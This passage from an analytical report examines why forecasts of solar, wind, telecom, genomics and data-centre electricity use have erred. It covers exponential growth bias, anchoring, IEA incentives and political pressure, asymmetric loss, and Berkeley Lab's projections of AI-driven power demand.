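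For onshore wind, respondents with broad knowledge of the industry and of several regions were more accurate than those who knew one component or region. The type of organisation respondents worked for made no measurable difference, which is some evidence that the errors did not come from employers' interests. The most accurate respondents were also more optimistic and gave wider ranges, but we can learn little from this, because optimists were bound to score well when nearly everyone was too pessimistic.

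### Specialists who expect more than the trend

Offshore wind costs rose between 2000 and 2014, so extending the trend would probably have predicted a further increase. Specialists instead correctly predicted that costs would start to fall, although they badly underestimated how fast.

Geothermal power will be a harder test of expert judgement. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) used cost data for 206 plants to estimate that costs have risen by about 20% with each doubling of global capacity. The IEA's 2024 geothermal report, which relied on expert elicitation, projected that costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. An 80% fall would require costs to drop by about 14% a year, close to solar power's rate in the 2010s. The projection relies partly on new drilling methods that would make more sites usable. Mueller and colleagues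 also interviewed 51 geothermal experts and concluded that these methods are unlikely to bring a rapid worldwide fall in costs, because rock and rules differ from site to site.

Specialists in other fields can also be optimistic. In German and Austrian surveys from the 1990s, cited in *Past speculations of the future*, people who rated themselves most knowledgeable about a technology tended to be more optimistic than those who knew somewhat less. We would expect the opposite if pessimism came simply from knowing the obstacles too well.

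### Experiments on exponential growth

Psychologists have a more basic explanation for low forecasts. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to extend a growing series too nearly in a straight line. In the classic experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue exponential series by intuition, from either numbers or graphs. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the results with a simple model:

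forecast = last value × (α × e^(βb))^t

Here b is the true growth rate and t is the number of years ahead. A perfect forecaster has α = 1 and β = 1. β is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account. For most participants, it was about 0.20 when the data were shown as numbers and only 0.04 when they were shown as graphs. α was usually 1 or slightly higher.

The series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for the years 1971 to 1975, reaches 22,026 in 1980 if it keeps growing at the same rate. With β = 0.20 and α = 1, a typical participant would answer about 400, which is too low by a factor of 55.

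Scientists increasingly cited the experiment during the Covid-19 pandemic to explain why people misjudged the spread of the virus, but Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, presents it as a case of flawed research that might become self-fulfilling. Later experiments, however, also found that people underestimate exponential growth. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots, either by pointing or by giving a number. The participants extended straight lines accurately and with little bias, so their difficulty was with exponential curves rather than extrapolation in general. A logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth looks like a straight line, reduced the error.

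Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found exponential growth bias even in highly educated people who knew about it. Their participants also vastly underestimated how much difference it makes to slow a fast-growing process, though they did somewhat better when the question gave doubling times. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy even though they had an incentive to be right.

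*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* found that giving people a longer data series did not improve their forecasts. If the same is true of analysts, another year of solar data would not by itself have corrected their intuitions.

### Whether the bias could explain the agencies' errors

Suppose people see a series that has grown by 29% a year to reach 100, and they estimate its value seven years later. Solar additions grew at that rate between 2018 and 2025. With the values of β from the classic experiment, and α = 1, a typical participant would answer about 143 from a table of numbers and about 107 from a graph. The answer from the graph is close to the IEA's flat projection of about 100 GW.

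The resemblance may well be a coincidence, because the IEA made its projection with a large energy model, not by eye. Intuition could still have affected the result indirectly. A modeller who finds a steep curve implausible may tighten a limit on growth. Xiao and colleagues report that reviewers objected to very low cost estimates, and those reviewers may have been relying on the same intuition. The experiments are consistent with this influence but do not show that it occurred.

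Exponential growth bias explains errors in cost forecasts much less well. A cost that falls by 12% in its first year, from 100 to 88, would reach zero in a little over eight years if it kept falling by 12 units a year. If it kept falling by 12% a year, it would still be about 35 by then. Extending falling costs in a straight line therefore produces forecasts that are too low, whereas the agencies and modellers forecast solar costs that were too high.

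Timmers and Wagenaar tested how well 35 students at Utrecht could extrapolate falling series. The students had 30 seconds for each of 21 series and were told not to use formulas. One group predicted the value for 1980, and the other predicted when the series would reach a given level. The students did far better than people usually do with rising series, and about a quarter of those predicting the 1980 value gave essentially correct answers.

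The table shows what the median student would expect a cost of 100 to become after five years. It uses the values fitted for that student from the series that started at about 1,000 (α = 0.92, β = 0.54).

| Yearly fall in cost | Correct value | Median student's answer | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (the earlier example) | 53 | 47 | −0.12 |
| 17% | 39 | 40 | about 0 |
| 42% (genome sequencing, 2001–2004) | 7 | 15 | +0.83 |

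The bias makes cost forecasts too high only when costs fall faster than about 17% a year, so it might have misled planners of genome sequencing but not people forecasting the cost of solar panels. At the rate solar costs fell, the median student would have forecast costs slightly too low.

The solar errors better fit people's habit of damping trends, which means expecting a rising series to rise less than it has so far and a falling one to fall less. Damping is often sensible, because most exponential growth eventually levels off and an energy analyst has no assurance that a trend will continue. The Utrecht students had little reason to do it, since they were asked to assume that nothing would stop the decline.

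Neither habit can explain the forecasts that were too high. Nuclear power was growing rapidly when the IAEA forecast 3,600 GW in 1975, but extending that growth in a straight line or damping it would have produced a far lower figure. Telecom executives apparently had no trouble believing that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. People can evidently believe in explosive growth when they are given the growth rate or have a story about why it should happen.

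### Anchoring on earlier forecasts

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number that is already available and adjust it too little. It is a more direct explanation for errors in regular outlooks, because an agency that revises an outlook always has last year's edition to hand. In its simplest form:

new forecast = old forecast + w × (what the evidence supports − old forecast)

where w is between 0 and 1. Suppose the old forecast is 100 GW, the evidence supports 600 GW, and w is 0.3. The next three editions will forecast 250, 355 and about 429 GW. Each revision is 70% as large as the one before, so Nordhaus's revision test would give a slope of 0.7.

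The repeated revisions that Nordhaus found are consistent with anchoring, but forecasters who were slow to take in news, or who used a model with the wrong growth rate, would produce the same pattern. In the IEA's forecasts of renewable capacity for 2022–2026, the second upward revision was larger than the first (424 GW against 404 GW). If the forecasters had anchored on the old number with a constant weight w, the second revision would have been smaller unless new evidence had arrived, and the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine did provide new evidence.

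The IEA's long-run solar projections are also hard to explain by anchoring on last year's numbers, because the agency readily updated its starting point and kept only the flat trend. If the IEA was anchored on anything, it was a rate of growth or the assumptions that produced it.

The 2015 wind survey supplied a default figure for the 2014 cost, which respondents could change. Wiser and colleagues suspected that this default might have anchored the answers, so in 2020 they required all respondents to give their own starting cost. The expected percentage falls in cost were about the same in both surveys, so the default probably did not cause the pessimism about future progress. However, this was not a controlled experiment, because the survey had changed in other ways and five years had passed.

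Anchoring on the previous forecast is a plausible cause of bias in energy forecasts, but the support for it is only indirect. A proper test would give all forecasters the same data and show the previous forecast to only half of them, chosen at random. The evidence on energy forecasts includes no such experiment.

Specialists may also keep forecasts of rapid improvement to themselves. Göke and colleagues point out that scenario developers often cannot tell at the time whether a departure from their projections is temporary or lasting, and that their scenarios must look credible to be used. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost within ten years, which is almost exactly how much the cost of solar systems fell between 2010 and 2020.

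## Institutional incentives: what documents, interviews and error patterns show

A specialist who expects ridicule for predicting an 80% fall in cost has a personal reason for caution. Organisations can have reasons too. They answer to the governments that fund them, follow published rules about what a baseline may assume, and may suffer more from one kind of mistake than another. Such motives are hard to prove, and critics often infer them from the same errors they are trying to explain.

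### The IEA's founders and clients

Oil-importing countries created the IEA after the oil crisis of 1973–74. Its main task was energy security, and according to Energy Monitor, fossil fuels were central to that task for most of its history. Some critics think this explains the agency's solar projections. In *IEA World Energy Outlook*, Teske reviewed the agency's outlooks from 2000 to 2020 and concluded that it had overestimated the future role of fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture and underestimated renewables. Carrington and Stephenson (2018) also judged the IEA's solar growth projections conservative.

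Mohn (2020), in *The gravity of status quo*, argued that the Outlook has a status quo bias that favours fossil fuels, and offered two kinds of cause. The bias could be accidental, arising from professional caution, the long life of energy equipment and the high cost of changing course. It is also consistent with the interests of the IEA's member countries and the agency's close connections to the oil industry. Either kind of cause would produce low solar forecasts, so we cannot tell from the solar record which is right.

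The IEA's errors outside wind and solar offer a little evidence about whether it favoured fossil fuels. An agency with that bias should have overestimated demand for them, but the 2004 Outlook greatly underestimated the growth of energy demand in China, which ran mostly on coal. The IEA's excessive hopes for carbon capture are more consistent with the bias, since that technology would let power stations go on burning coal. CICERO's *Oil & gas in a low carbon world*, a commentary from a Norwegian climate research centre, cites both China and carbon capture as evidence that the agency's mistakes were not confined to wind and solar.

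The agency's founding purpose is ambiguous evidence of bias. Countries that import oil stand to gain from whatever replaces it, so their agency had some reason to welcome new energy sources. The argument that it was biased against them is stronger for members such as the United States that also produce a lot of oil and gas.

Muttitt (2018), in *Off Track*, a report for the campaign group Oil Change International, alleged that two of the Outlook's authors were on secondment from oil companies, which paid them. If true, this gave the industry access to the people writing the Outlook, but it doesn't show that the two changed any solar projections. The magazine Corporate Knights complained that the IEA used historical cost data from the International Renewable Energy Agency but refused to adopt its cost projections. The refusal is weak evidence of bias, because the other agency exists to promote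 renewables. The magazine also reported that in 2012 industry watchers were already pointing out that the IEA assumed solar costs several times the market price. This is more damaging, because the IEA then had little excuse for not knowing about the problem when it prepared later editions.

The best interview evidence concerns oil. For *A Question of Authenticity*, Gaede and Meadowcroft (2016) interviewed key participants in a dispute over whether the Outlook's projections of world oil supply favoured the status quo. They compared the views of the agency's sympathisers and critics, and reviewed the editions from 1998 to 2008. They concluded that the dispute had less to do with whether people wanted to preserve the existing energy system than with whether a speaker seemed authentic. The interviews show how each side understood the accusation, but they don't show whether anyone deliberately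 altered a figure, and the editions reviewed predate most of the solar errors.

A change in the IEA's mission provides a rough test of whether the mission determines its forecasts. In 2022 its governing board reinforced a mission to guide countries towards net-zero energy systems, according to *Energy Delusions*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, an American think tank that opposes this shift. If the mission determined the forecasts, those for renewables should have become too high. The IEA raised its five-year renewables forecast by 28% that December, but it was still too low. The test is weak because the energy crisis of 2022 also pushed the forecast up, and an agency may need years to rebuild its models.

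### Baseline rules and the scenario defence

Rules for how forecasts treat future policy are the best-documented institutional cause of error, because the agencies publish them. The EIA's central case must follow current law. In the IEA's revived Current Policies Scenario, existing policies continue past their end dates but never get stricter, while in the Stated Policies Scenario they keep tightening. The IEA's example is Japan's fuel standard, which requires new cars to average about 4 litres per 100 kilometres in 2030. The Current Policies Scenario keeps that figure indefinitely, and the Stated Policies Scenario lowers it to about 3 litres by 2050. According to Koomey, the 2017 version of the Current Policies Scenario let policies lapse when they expired, so the revived scenario is less strict about expiry dates.

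Such a rule makes forecasts for renewables too low when governments add support and too high when they withdraw it, as the US government did in 2025. Governments mostly added support, so the rule produced a long run of low forecasts. But the IEA's caution extends beyond policy. Both scenarios have always included judgements about how fast new technologies can overcome obstacles. In the 2025 edition of the stricter scenario, electric cars' share of sales never rises above its present low level in India or the United States (Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA*).

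The IEA's standing defence is that its numbers should not be scored as predictions. *World Energy Outlook 2020* states that the Outlook "is not, and has never been, a forecast". A blog post from ISEP, an energy policy group at Johns Hopkins University, also rejects the charge of bias, describing the Outlook as a set of scenarios showing what might happen under different policies.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Hits and Misses* accepts the distinction between scenarios and forecasts but argues that a scenario must be plausible to be useful in practice. Readers can check plausibility against outcomes. The IEA also judges which futures are unlikely, which goes some way towards forecasting. In 2020 it said it was "difficult to imagine" the Current Policies Scenario prevailing, and in 2025 it called sustained growth in coal demand "highly unlikely".

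Many readers treat the IEA's scenarios as forecasts. When the agency revived the Current Policies Scenario, which has stricter assumptions, it kept the Stated Policies Scenario from the year before, in which oil demand still peaked around 2030. The trade magazine New Energy World nevertheless called the change "a notable revision" and ran the headline *IEA scenarios see no oil demand peak before 2050* (2025). NCEA's *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* refers to "IEA forecasts" built on the scenarios, and American critics called business as usual the "likely scenario".

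Göke and colleagues suggest why disclaimers have so little effect. Drawing on the sociologist Jens Beckert, they argue that a shared forecast lets people coordinate their decisions and partly relieves them of responsibility if those decisions turn out badly. An official with a budget to defend therefore benefits from treating the central scenario as a forecast. A scenario's source also matters. In one study they cite, researchers avoided citing an environmental group's scenario because it would not "look serious", although they did not question its quality.

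### When a biased forecast is rational

An agency might also forecast low on purpose. Suppose each unit by which a forecast is too high costs the forecaster H, and each unit by which it is too low costs L. Let P be the probability that the outcome falls below the forecast. Raising the forecast by one small unit adds a cost of H if the outcome is below it and saves L if the outcome is above it. The best forecast is the point where the two balance:

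P × H = (1 − P) × L

so P = L / (H + L)

If forecasting too high is as bad as forecasting too low, P is 1/2 and the best forecast is the median. If forecasting too high is three times as bad, P is 1/4 and the best forecast is the 25th percentile.

Unequal losses can justify a large bias when the future is very uncertain. In Wagenvoort's tests on past technologies, roughly half of the outcomes were within a factor of 2.5 of the forecast. If errors of that size are equally common in both directions, about a quarter of outcomes fall below the median forecast divided by 2.5. An agency for which overestimates are three times as harmful as equally large underestimates should therefore publish about 40% of its median estimate. If the errors also follow a bell curve on a log scale, publishing a sixth of the median would be justified only if overestimates were about ten times as harmful.

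An energy agency may have more to lose from forecasting too much solar power than too little. If it forecasts a boom that never comes, a government may build too few power stations and blame the agency for the shortage. If it forecasts too little, the people harmed may never connect the harm with the forecast. This explanation is an inference, as neither the IEA nor the EIA says that it lowers its solar forecasts for this reason.

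The pattern of revisions gives some evidence against this explanation. As a target date approaches, uncertainty shrinks and the 25th percentile moves up towards the median, so a rational forecaster with these losses would tend to raise the forecast for a given year, but the rise should be modest. If the standard error of a one-year forecast is 0.4 log units and grows with the square root of the horizon, moving from four years ahead to two raises the 25th percentile by about 17%. The IEA raised its forecast for 2022–2026 by 76% in two years, and the war in Ukraine can't explain all of the difference, since the first increase came before it.

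Auffhammer tests the EIA's forecasts by working backwards from the errors to the losses that would make them rational. In the simplest version, a rational forecaster who was too high in 19 years out of 20 must have thought forecasting too low was 19 times as bad as forecasting too high. Auffhammer then checks whether information the agency had at the time could still have predicted the errors.

The EIA's forecasts of energy intensity were nearly always too high. A desire to avoid overestimating efficiency could explain this, but it is hard to see why the agency would have worried about that so much more than about underestimating it. Supporting that explanation would require separate evidence of what the agency stood to lose.

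Even if the losses are real, a single forecast deliberately set high or low serves some users badly. A panel manufacturer loses if a high forecast leads it to build too many factories, while a grid company's losses come from building too few power lines because the forecast was low. If an agency publishes the median and a range, each user can choose the percentile that suits its own losses.

### American pressure and the Current Policies Scenario

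By 2024 some of the IEA's most vocal critics were accusing it of bias against oil. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Recapping a Respectful Dialogue About IEA Analysis* reproduces an exchange that began when Bob McNally, a former White House adviser, criticised the agency's changed mission in the Wall Street Journal. In December 2024, Republican staff in the US Senate published a report called *Energy Security Mission*, subtitled "IEA Has Forgotten Why It Was Established".

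The Trump administration had more leverage. The United States pays 14% of the agency's budget according to Evans and Nam, or about a quarter according to a Reuters story in Offshore Engineer, *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026). In July 2025 Politico reported a growing American campaign to pressure the agency. Some Republicans objected that the IEA discouraged investment in fossil fuels by projecting early peaks in demand. In November the agency brought back the Current Policies Scenario and put it ahead of the other scenarios in its Outlook. In that scenario, oil demand rises 11% and gas demand 31% by 2050.

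Evans and Nam attribute the scenario's return to this pressure. The IEA, however, says it dropped the scenario in 2020 because of turmoil in energy markets and rapid policy changes during the pandemic, and that there was "merit in revisiting" it once the pandemic and the energy crisis had passed.

The public record documents the pressure, the funding and the sequence of events, but it is only a reasonable inference that the pressure led the IEA to revive the scenario. The IEA's explanation is incomplete because in 2020 it had also called the scenario hard to imagine. However, a halt in the strengthening of climate policy was easier to imagine in 2025, when the United States was withdrawing support for wind and solar. The agency could have had both a good analytical reason to revive the scenario and political pressure to do so.

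Governments had influenced the choice of scenarios before. The IEA says it developed the Net Zero scenario at the request of the presidency of the 2021 UN climate summit. Adding a scenario is different from changing the figures in an existing one. If American pressure had changed the figures in the Stated Policies Scenario, they should have moved sharply towards fossil fuels. In 2025 the scenario's projections for 2030 rose by about 6% for coal and 7% for gas, and its projected peak in gas demand moved from before 2030 to 2035. Actual changes in US policy could explain much of that.

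The pressure continued in September 2026, when the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the United States would leave the IEA unless it reformed, and complained of scenarios that were "more politically popular". Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the next Outlook, published in November, kept the Current Policies Scenario and that the main scenarios had changed little. Renewables become the world's largest energy source in the early 2040s, as they did in the previous year's Stated Policies Scenario. So far the pressure seems to have affected which scenarios the agency publishes, and how prominently, more than what it calculates.

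Whatever its motive, the IEA revived a scenario with a poor record on new technologies. *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*, from RMI, an American institute that promotes clean energy, found that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles had spread up to two to three times as fast as the scenario's 2019 version projected. The scenario's record on coal is more mixed, because coal demand kept rising until recently.

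### Forecasts that change the outcome

In April 2019 a group of scientists, investors and campaigners asked the IEA to overhaul the Outlook. According to Axios' *IEA's reports spark a metaphysical debate over the energy future* (2019), the dispute was about whether the Outlook reflects policy and investment or shapes them. Several experts firmly rejected the idea that the Outlook was holding back clean energy.

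A simple model shows how such an effect would alter an audit. Let F be the forecast and A the outcome:

A = a + k × F

Here k is the extra amount that people build for each extra unit forecast, and a is the amount they would build regardless of the forecast. The only forecast that comes true is a / (1 − k). Suppose that a is 350 GW and k is 0.3, so the accurate forecast is 500 GW. If the agency instead forecasts 100 GW, the world builds 380 GW. An auditor would find the forecast 280 GW too low, although it was 400 GW below the one that would have come true. The agency's caution would also have reduced the amount of solar built by 120 GW.

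The effect can also be negative (k below zero), because a government that sees a forecast of rapid growth may decide that solar no longer needs subsidies. If k is −0.3 and a is 650 GW, the accurate forecast is again 500 GW, but a forecast of 100 GW leads to 620 GW. The measured error is then 520 GW, although the agency's forecast was only 400 GW below the accurate one.

Neither case explains why a forecast would be biased to begin with. An agency could allow for k if it knew the value, and otherwise should have learned from its errors. A forecast's influence on the outcome causes bias only if the agency chooses its numbers to steer people. Nobody has shown that the IEA did this with solar power.

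The evidence that forecasts influence investment is mostly historical. Göke and colleagues cite research that found energy scenarios decisive for the success of the German anti-nuclear movement. Those scenarios used official economic forecasts and so avoided controversial assumptions about growth. The same research attributed the failure of similar efforts in France to rigid assumptions about energy consumption. This suggests that influence depends on credibility, and that authors who want credibility have a reason to stay close to official views. Göke and colleagues make this point about government agencies, whose scenarios avoid innovation and reflect political consensus.

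Energy Monitor reported on a study suggesting that the IEA's bias had slowed solar and wind power. That is possible, but solar power boomed anyway, so enough investors evidently ignored the agency's flat projections. A low forecast can even attract people who think it is wrong, as when Craig McCaw bought mobile licences that others thought nearly worthless.

### How well the explanations fit telecom and genomics

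Only the first explanation in the table predicts a fixed direction of error for a given institution and technology.

| Explanation | Errors it predicts | Telecom | Genome sequencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to clients | Too high for the clients' technology, too low for its rivals | Fits high spectrum estimates, not low subscriber forecasts | Fits high forecasts of data, not cautious cost targets |
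| Baselines limited to existing policy | Too low if governments add support, too high if they withdraw it | Hardly applies | Hardly applies |
| Asymmetric loss | Either direction, depending on which mistake costs more | Can fit both kinds of error | Can fit both kinds of error |
| Political pressure | Whatever the government or funder wants | Possible for price caps | Possible for national plans |
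| Forecasts that change outcomes | No direction by itself | Possible for spectrum | Likely for the $1,000 genome |

The client explanation fits nuclear power well, since the IAEA promotes nuclear energy and its forecasts were too high for decades. It explains the low forecasts for mobile phones poorly. A wish to protect its fixed lines could explain why AT&T underestimated mobile phones, but not why Motorola, which made them, also repeatedly forecast far too few. The ITU's 1995 forecast was much too low as well, although the ITU had reason to favour high subscriber forecasts if it wanted more spectrum for mobile networks.

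Asymmetric loss could plausibly explain all of these errors, but they are weak evidence for it because it can explain an error in either direction. A mobile operator that forecasts low is less likely to miss its targets, while a spectrum planner who forecasts low may be blamed for congestion. A laboratory that promises a modest fall in cost will probably keep its promise, while the manager of a data archive may prefer spare disks to running out of space.

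The $1,000 genome is the clearest case of a partly self-fulfilling number, if Liu and colleagues are right that the institute's grants led to the new sequencing machines. The institute intended this effect, since it published the number as a target and paid laboratories to reach it.

### Changes the agencies made

In 2020 the IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario and revised its solar costs. New analysis suggested that solar power was 20–50% cheaper than the agency had thought, according to an article republished by Resilience (2020). Partly for that reason, the main scenario in the 2020 Outlook had 43% more solar output in 2040 than the one in the 2018 edition.

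The IEA's forecasts did not become accurate quickly. In November 2020, a month after that Outlook, the agency published the five-year forecast for renewables that turned out to be less than half of what the world built. Dropping the stricter scenario could not have helped much, because the 2019 Stated Policies Scenario was not much closer to the outcome than the stricter one, as RMI points out. Later five-year forecasts were more accurate, but they had less time to go wrong, and the agency had raised them after seeing the boom begin.

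The Net Zero scenario did better on solar power, although the IEA never offered it as likely. By 2025 the world was installing solar panels and batteries at roughly the rate that the original 2021 version had set for 2030. But a planner who adopted that scenario would also have assumed that energy efficiency would improve by 4% a year, and the actual rate fell below 2%.

The EIA now calls its central case the Counterfactual Baseline, which may discourage people from reading it as a forecast but does not make the numbers more accurate. Elder and colleagues propose that modellers go further by testing many uncertain assumptions and publishing explanations of how the energy system works instead of relying on projections. They warn that users who discover how unreliable projections are may dismiss models altogether. Their proposal would reduce misplaced confidence, but a company deciding how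 many power lines to build would still need a numerical forecast.

The IEA's latest Outlook puts some of the possible change outside its main scenarios. The agency calls the 2026 crisis over the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil and gas route, the largest energy shock in history and says it is speeding up the switch to electricity, yet the main scenarios changed little. According to Evans, oil and gas use falls faster in a separate "case" in which governments respond more strongly. The IEA did something similar in November 2020 with its "accelerated case" for renewables, which its main forecast soon overtook.

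## Government forecasts about AI

The longest record of government forecasts about AI covers the electricity used by data centres, which house the servers that run AI models and most online services. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a forecast in 2007, a decade before AI accounted for much of that electricity use, and it was too high. The next major US government forecast, from 2016, was too low. Newer forecasts run to 2028 and beyond, so it is too early to score them properly.

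### The 2007 forecast

At the request of Congress, EPA (2007) estimated that American data centres used 61 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2006, more than twice as much as in 2000. It expected their use to exceed 100 TWh by 2011 if efficiency kept improving at its recent pace. In a fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Energy equated a 10% saving with 10.7 TWh, so the full forecast was about 107 TWh.

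The EPA calculated electricity use as

E = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …) × overhead

where n is the number of devices of each type, such as servers and disk drives, and p is the electricity that each one uses in a year. The overhead accounts for cooling and power equipment. In 2006 this equipment used half of all the electricity, so the overhead was 2.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) estimated that data centers consumed 70 TWh in 2014, only 4% more than in 2010. Consumption in 2011 was therefore about 68 TWh, and the EPA's forecast for that year was 1.6 times as high, a log error of +0.45. The EPA had calculated that the growth it expected would require ten more large power plants, but by the same arithmetic the actual growth required one or two.

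Koomey (2011), in *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010*, concluded that consumption was low mainly because companies had installed fewer servers than the EPA predicted. Efficiency improvements mattered less, and the EPA had already included recent gains in its forecast.

But a company can need fewer servers because it uses them more efficiently. Shehabi and colleagues found that server shipments grew 15% a year in 2000–2005 but only 5% a year in 2005–2010. They attributed the slowdown partly to the recession and partly to virtualisation, which lets one machine do the work of several. Sarah Smith, one of the researchers, gave the example of replacing five servers that each run at about 10% of capacity with one that runs at closer to 50% (Berkeley Lab, 2016). Neither study separates the effect of virtualisation from that of the recession.

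The EPA based its server numbers on industry estimates, and it looked five years ahead because shipment forecasts went no further. Some of its error therefore came from the industry overestimating its own sales.

The agency also calculated how much electricity better practices could save. Consumption in 2011 would have been about 84 TWh in its "improved operation" scenario and about 47 TWh in its "best practice" scenario. Actual consumption fell between the two. A planner who had considered both scenarios plausible would have been well prepared, but the EPA presented them as opportunities for policy, with 107 TWh as what to expect otherwise. The forecast may also have helped prevent the growth it predicted by encouraging companies to save electricity, although Koomey's finding about server numbers suggests that this was not the main reason for the error.

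### The 2016 forecast

The Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had led the EPA's study team and also produced the 2016 report. This time it projected that consumption would barely grow, reaching 73 TWh in 2020. It calculated that data centres would have used over 600 TWh more across the decade without the efficiency gains made since 2010.

Arman Shehabi complained in 2016 that people still believed data centres' electricity use was doubling every five years. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimated that consumption had again more than doubled in five years, from 76 TWh in 2018 to 176 TWh in 2023.

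If consumption had grown at a steady rate between those dates, it would have been about 106 TWh in 2020. Growth was accelerating, so the true figure was probably somewhat lower. The 2016 forecast for 2020 was too low by up to 31% (a log error of −0.37).

That comparison understates the forecast's error, because the forecast started from too high an estimate of consumption in 2014. The 2024 report cut that estimate from 70 to 58 TWh. From this lower base, consumption grew by as much as 83% in six years, compared with the 4% the laboratory had projected. The revision also makes the EPA's forecast look worse. If American data centres used only about 58 TWh in 2011, the forecast was 1.8 times actual consumption.

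The laboratory had several reasons for the revision, including slightly lower shipment figures and better data on where companies kept their servers. It had also overestimated the power use of the most powerful servers, because the 2016 team had extended an old trend at a constant yearly percentage. This gave far higher values than those of any server manufacturers later built. Few companies owned such machines, but the mistake still raised the total noticeably.

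The outcome figures are estimates that can be revised, because nobody meters all the data centres in the United States. They come from the same kind of model as the forecasts, mostly from the same laboratory. Koomey, whose 2011 study provides a separate check on the EPA's forecast, also co-authored the 2016 and 2024 reports.

Shehabi and colleagues blame the 2016 error on the rise of AI. In 2017, servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run, became numerous enough to affect total consumption. None of the 2016 report's scenarios allowed for a new source of demand. Its alternatives to the central projection assumed greater efficiency and lowered consumption in 2020 by 10% to 45%. The only higher scenario was a hypothetical one in which efficiency had stopped improving in 2010.

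AI was probably not the only cause. In announcing its 2024 report, Berkeley Lab attributed the growth between 2017 and 2023 largely to AI servers, but the report also cites continued growth in ordinary servers. The laboratory's latest estimates, by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, show the number of servers rising from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024. Only 4.2 million of the 2024 servers had GPUs or other AI accelerators. Each of those uses much more electricity than an ordinary server, so these counts understate AI's role. But the 2016 team had expected the number of servers to grow by only 40% in the decade to 2020, and it seems to have underestimated demand for ordinary computing too.

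Both forecasts continued recent trends that then changed. The EPA's forecast implied growth of about 12% a year, roughly the rate since 2000, and the laboratory's implied less than 1%, also close to the recent rate. Simply extrapolating the trend would have produced about the same errors in the same directions, whereas for solar power it would have corrected much of the agencies' pessimism.

The two forecasts erred in opposite directions, which is not evidence of systematic bias, though two forecasts are hardly enough to show whether bias exists. Both errors came from a baseline that assumed current trends would continue. The 2007 forecast was too high because efficiency gains and slower sales broke the trend, and the later one was too low because new demand broke it after 2016. The EIA's rule of assuming current law has a similar weakness, but Congress mostly changed the law in one direction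 for years, so the resulting errors would tend to be one-sided.

### Berkeley Lab's forecasts for 2028 and 2030

After the rise of AI, the laboratory stopped giving a single central figure. Its 2024 report projected that American data centres would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity.

The first result was at the low end. Smith and colleagues put consumption in 2024 at 192 TWh, 14% more than in 2023. They now expect 464 TWh in 2028, which would require growth of about 25% a year from 2024, and 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Their model projects growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, so the figures for those years will be an early test.

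For 2028, the new figure is only 3% above the middle of the old range. In Nordhaus's revision test, such a small change would suggest that the first forecast had used the available information well. But it conceals large changes in the inputs that happened to cancel out:

- Market analysts cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030, in some cases by half.
- The laboratory halved its estimate of how hard servers work when they run finished AI models.
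- It added custom AI chips, such as Google's, which the 2024 report had left out.
- It raised its estimates of how much power each AI server uses, to reflect newer chips.
- The forecast for shipments of all servers in 2028 rose by 20%.

Some of these changes are connected, because chipmakers are moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips, which lowered forecasts of the number of chips and raised forecasts of revenue. Still, a reader who looked only at the total couldn't tell how uncertain the forecast was.

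How hard the servers work matters because of the way the model calculates a server's average power:

average power = working power × u + idle power × (1 − u)

Here u is the server's utilisation, the average share of its computing capacity in use over the year. An AI server that draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle averages 4.4 kilowatts at 40% utilisation and 3.2 at 20%. If it draws 3 kilowatts when idle, it averages 4.5 at 30% utilisation. In the laboratory's model, similar changes to utilisation and idle power, with the same number of servers, raise the forecast for 2030 by over 20%, to 782 TWh.

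The evidence for these values comes partly from the industry. The 2024 report assumed 40% utilisation for servers running finished models, after conversations with data-centre experts. Other experts then told the laboratory that the true figure was much lower, because companies need enough servers for the busiest hours and underuse many of them the rest of the time. Smith and colleagues accepted this but said they had no measurements to confirm it.

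The laboratory's measurements showed that an idle AI server draws about 20% of its maximum power. Some industry experts suggested that the figure could reach 50% in commercial use, because operators may keep servers in a more active state so that they respond faster. A hardware architect at a large chipmaker supported the 20% figure but could not say whether it would hold once customers ran the machines themselves. The laboratory kept 20% in its main case and tested 30% as an alternative.

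The laboratory's shipment numbers come from the market research firms IDC and Omdia. Analysts in this market use manufacturers' production plans, component supplies and spending data, and estimate chip numbers by dividing expected revenue by an assumed average price. IDC counts all custom AI chips as installed in the US, although Google rents out computing time on its chips in places such as the Netherlands and Taiwan. This probably makes the US forecast somewhat too high. In one alternative case, the laboratory cuts AI chip shipments by 15% to allow for foreign installations and further downward revisions, which lowers the 2030 figure to 578 TWh.

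The government depends on the industry for much of its information about how many machines there will be and how they will run, though this does not mean that the companies are misleading anyone. The dependence goes back to at least 2011, when Google gave Koomey an upper limit on its electricity use but not the exact number. Even the limit was more than Google appears to have revealed before.

It is also unclear how far ahead existing orders can inform forecasts. In a conference presentation, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith (2025) said that forecasts three to four years ahead can be based on chip orders and construction already under way, and that longer-range forecasts are much more speculative. The 2026 report gives a shorter horizon of six months to two years for chip orders, and its forecast for 2030 goes well beyond that.

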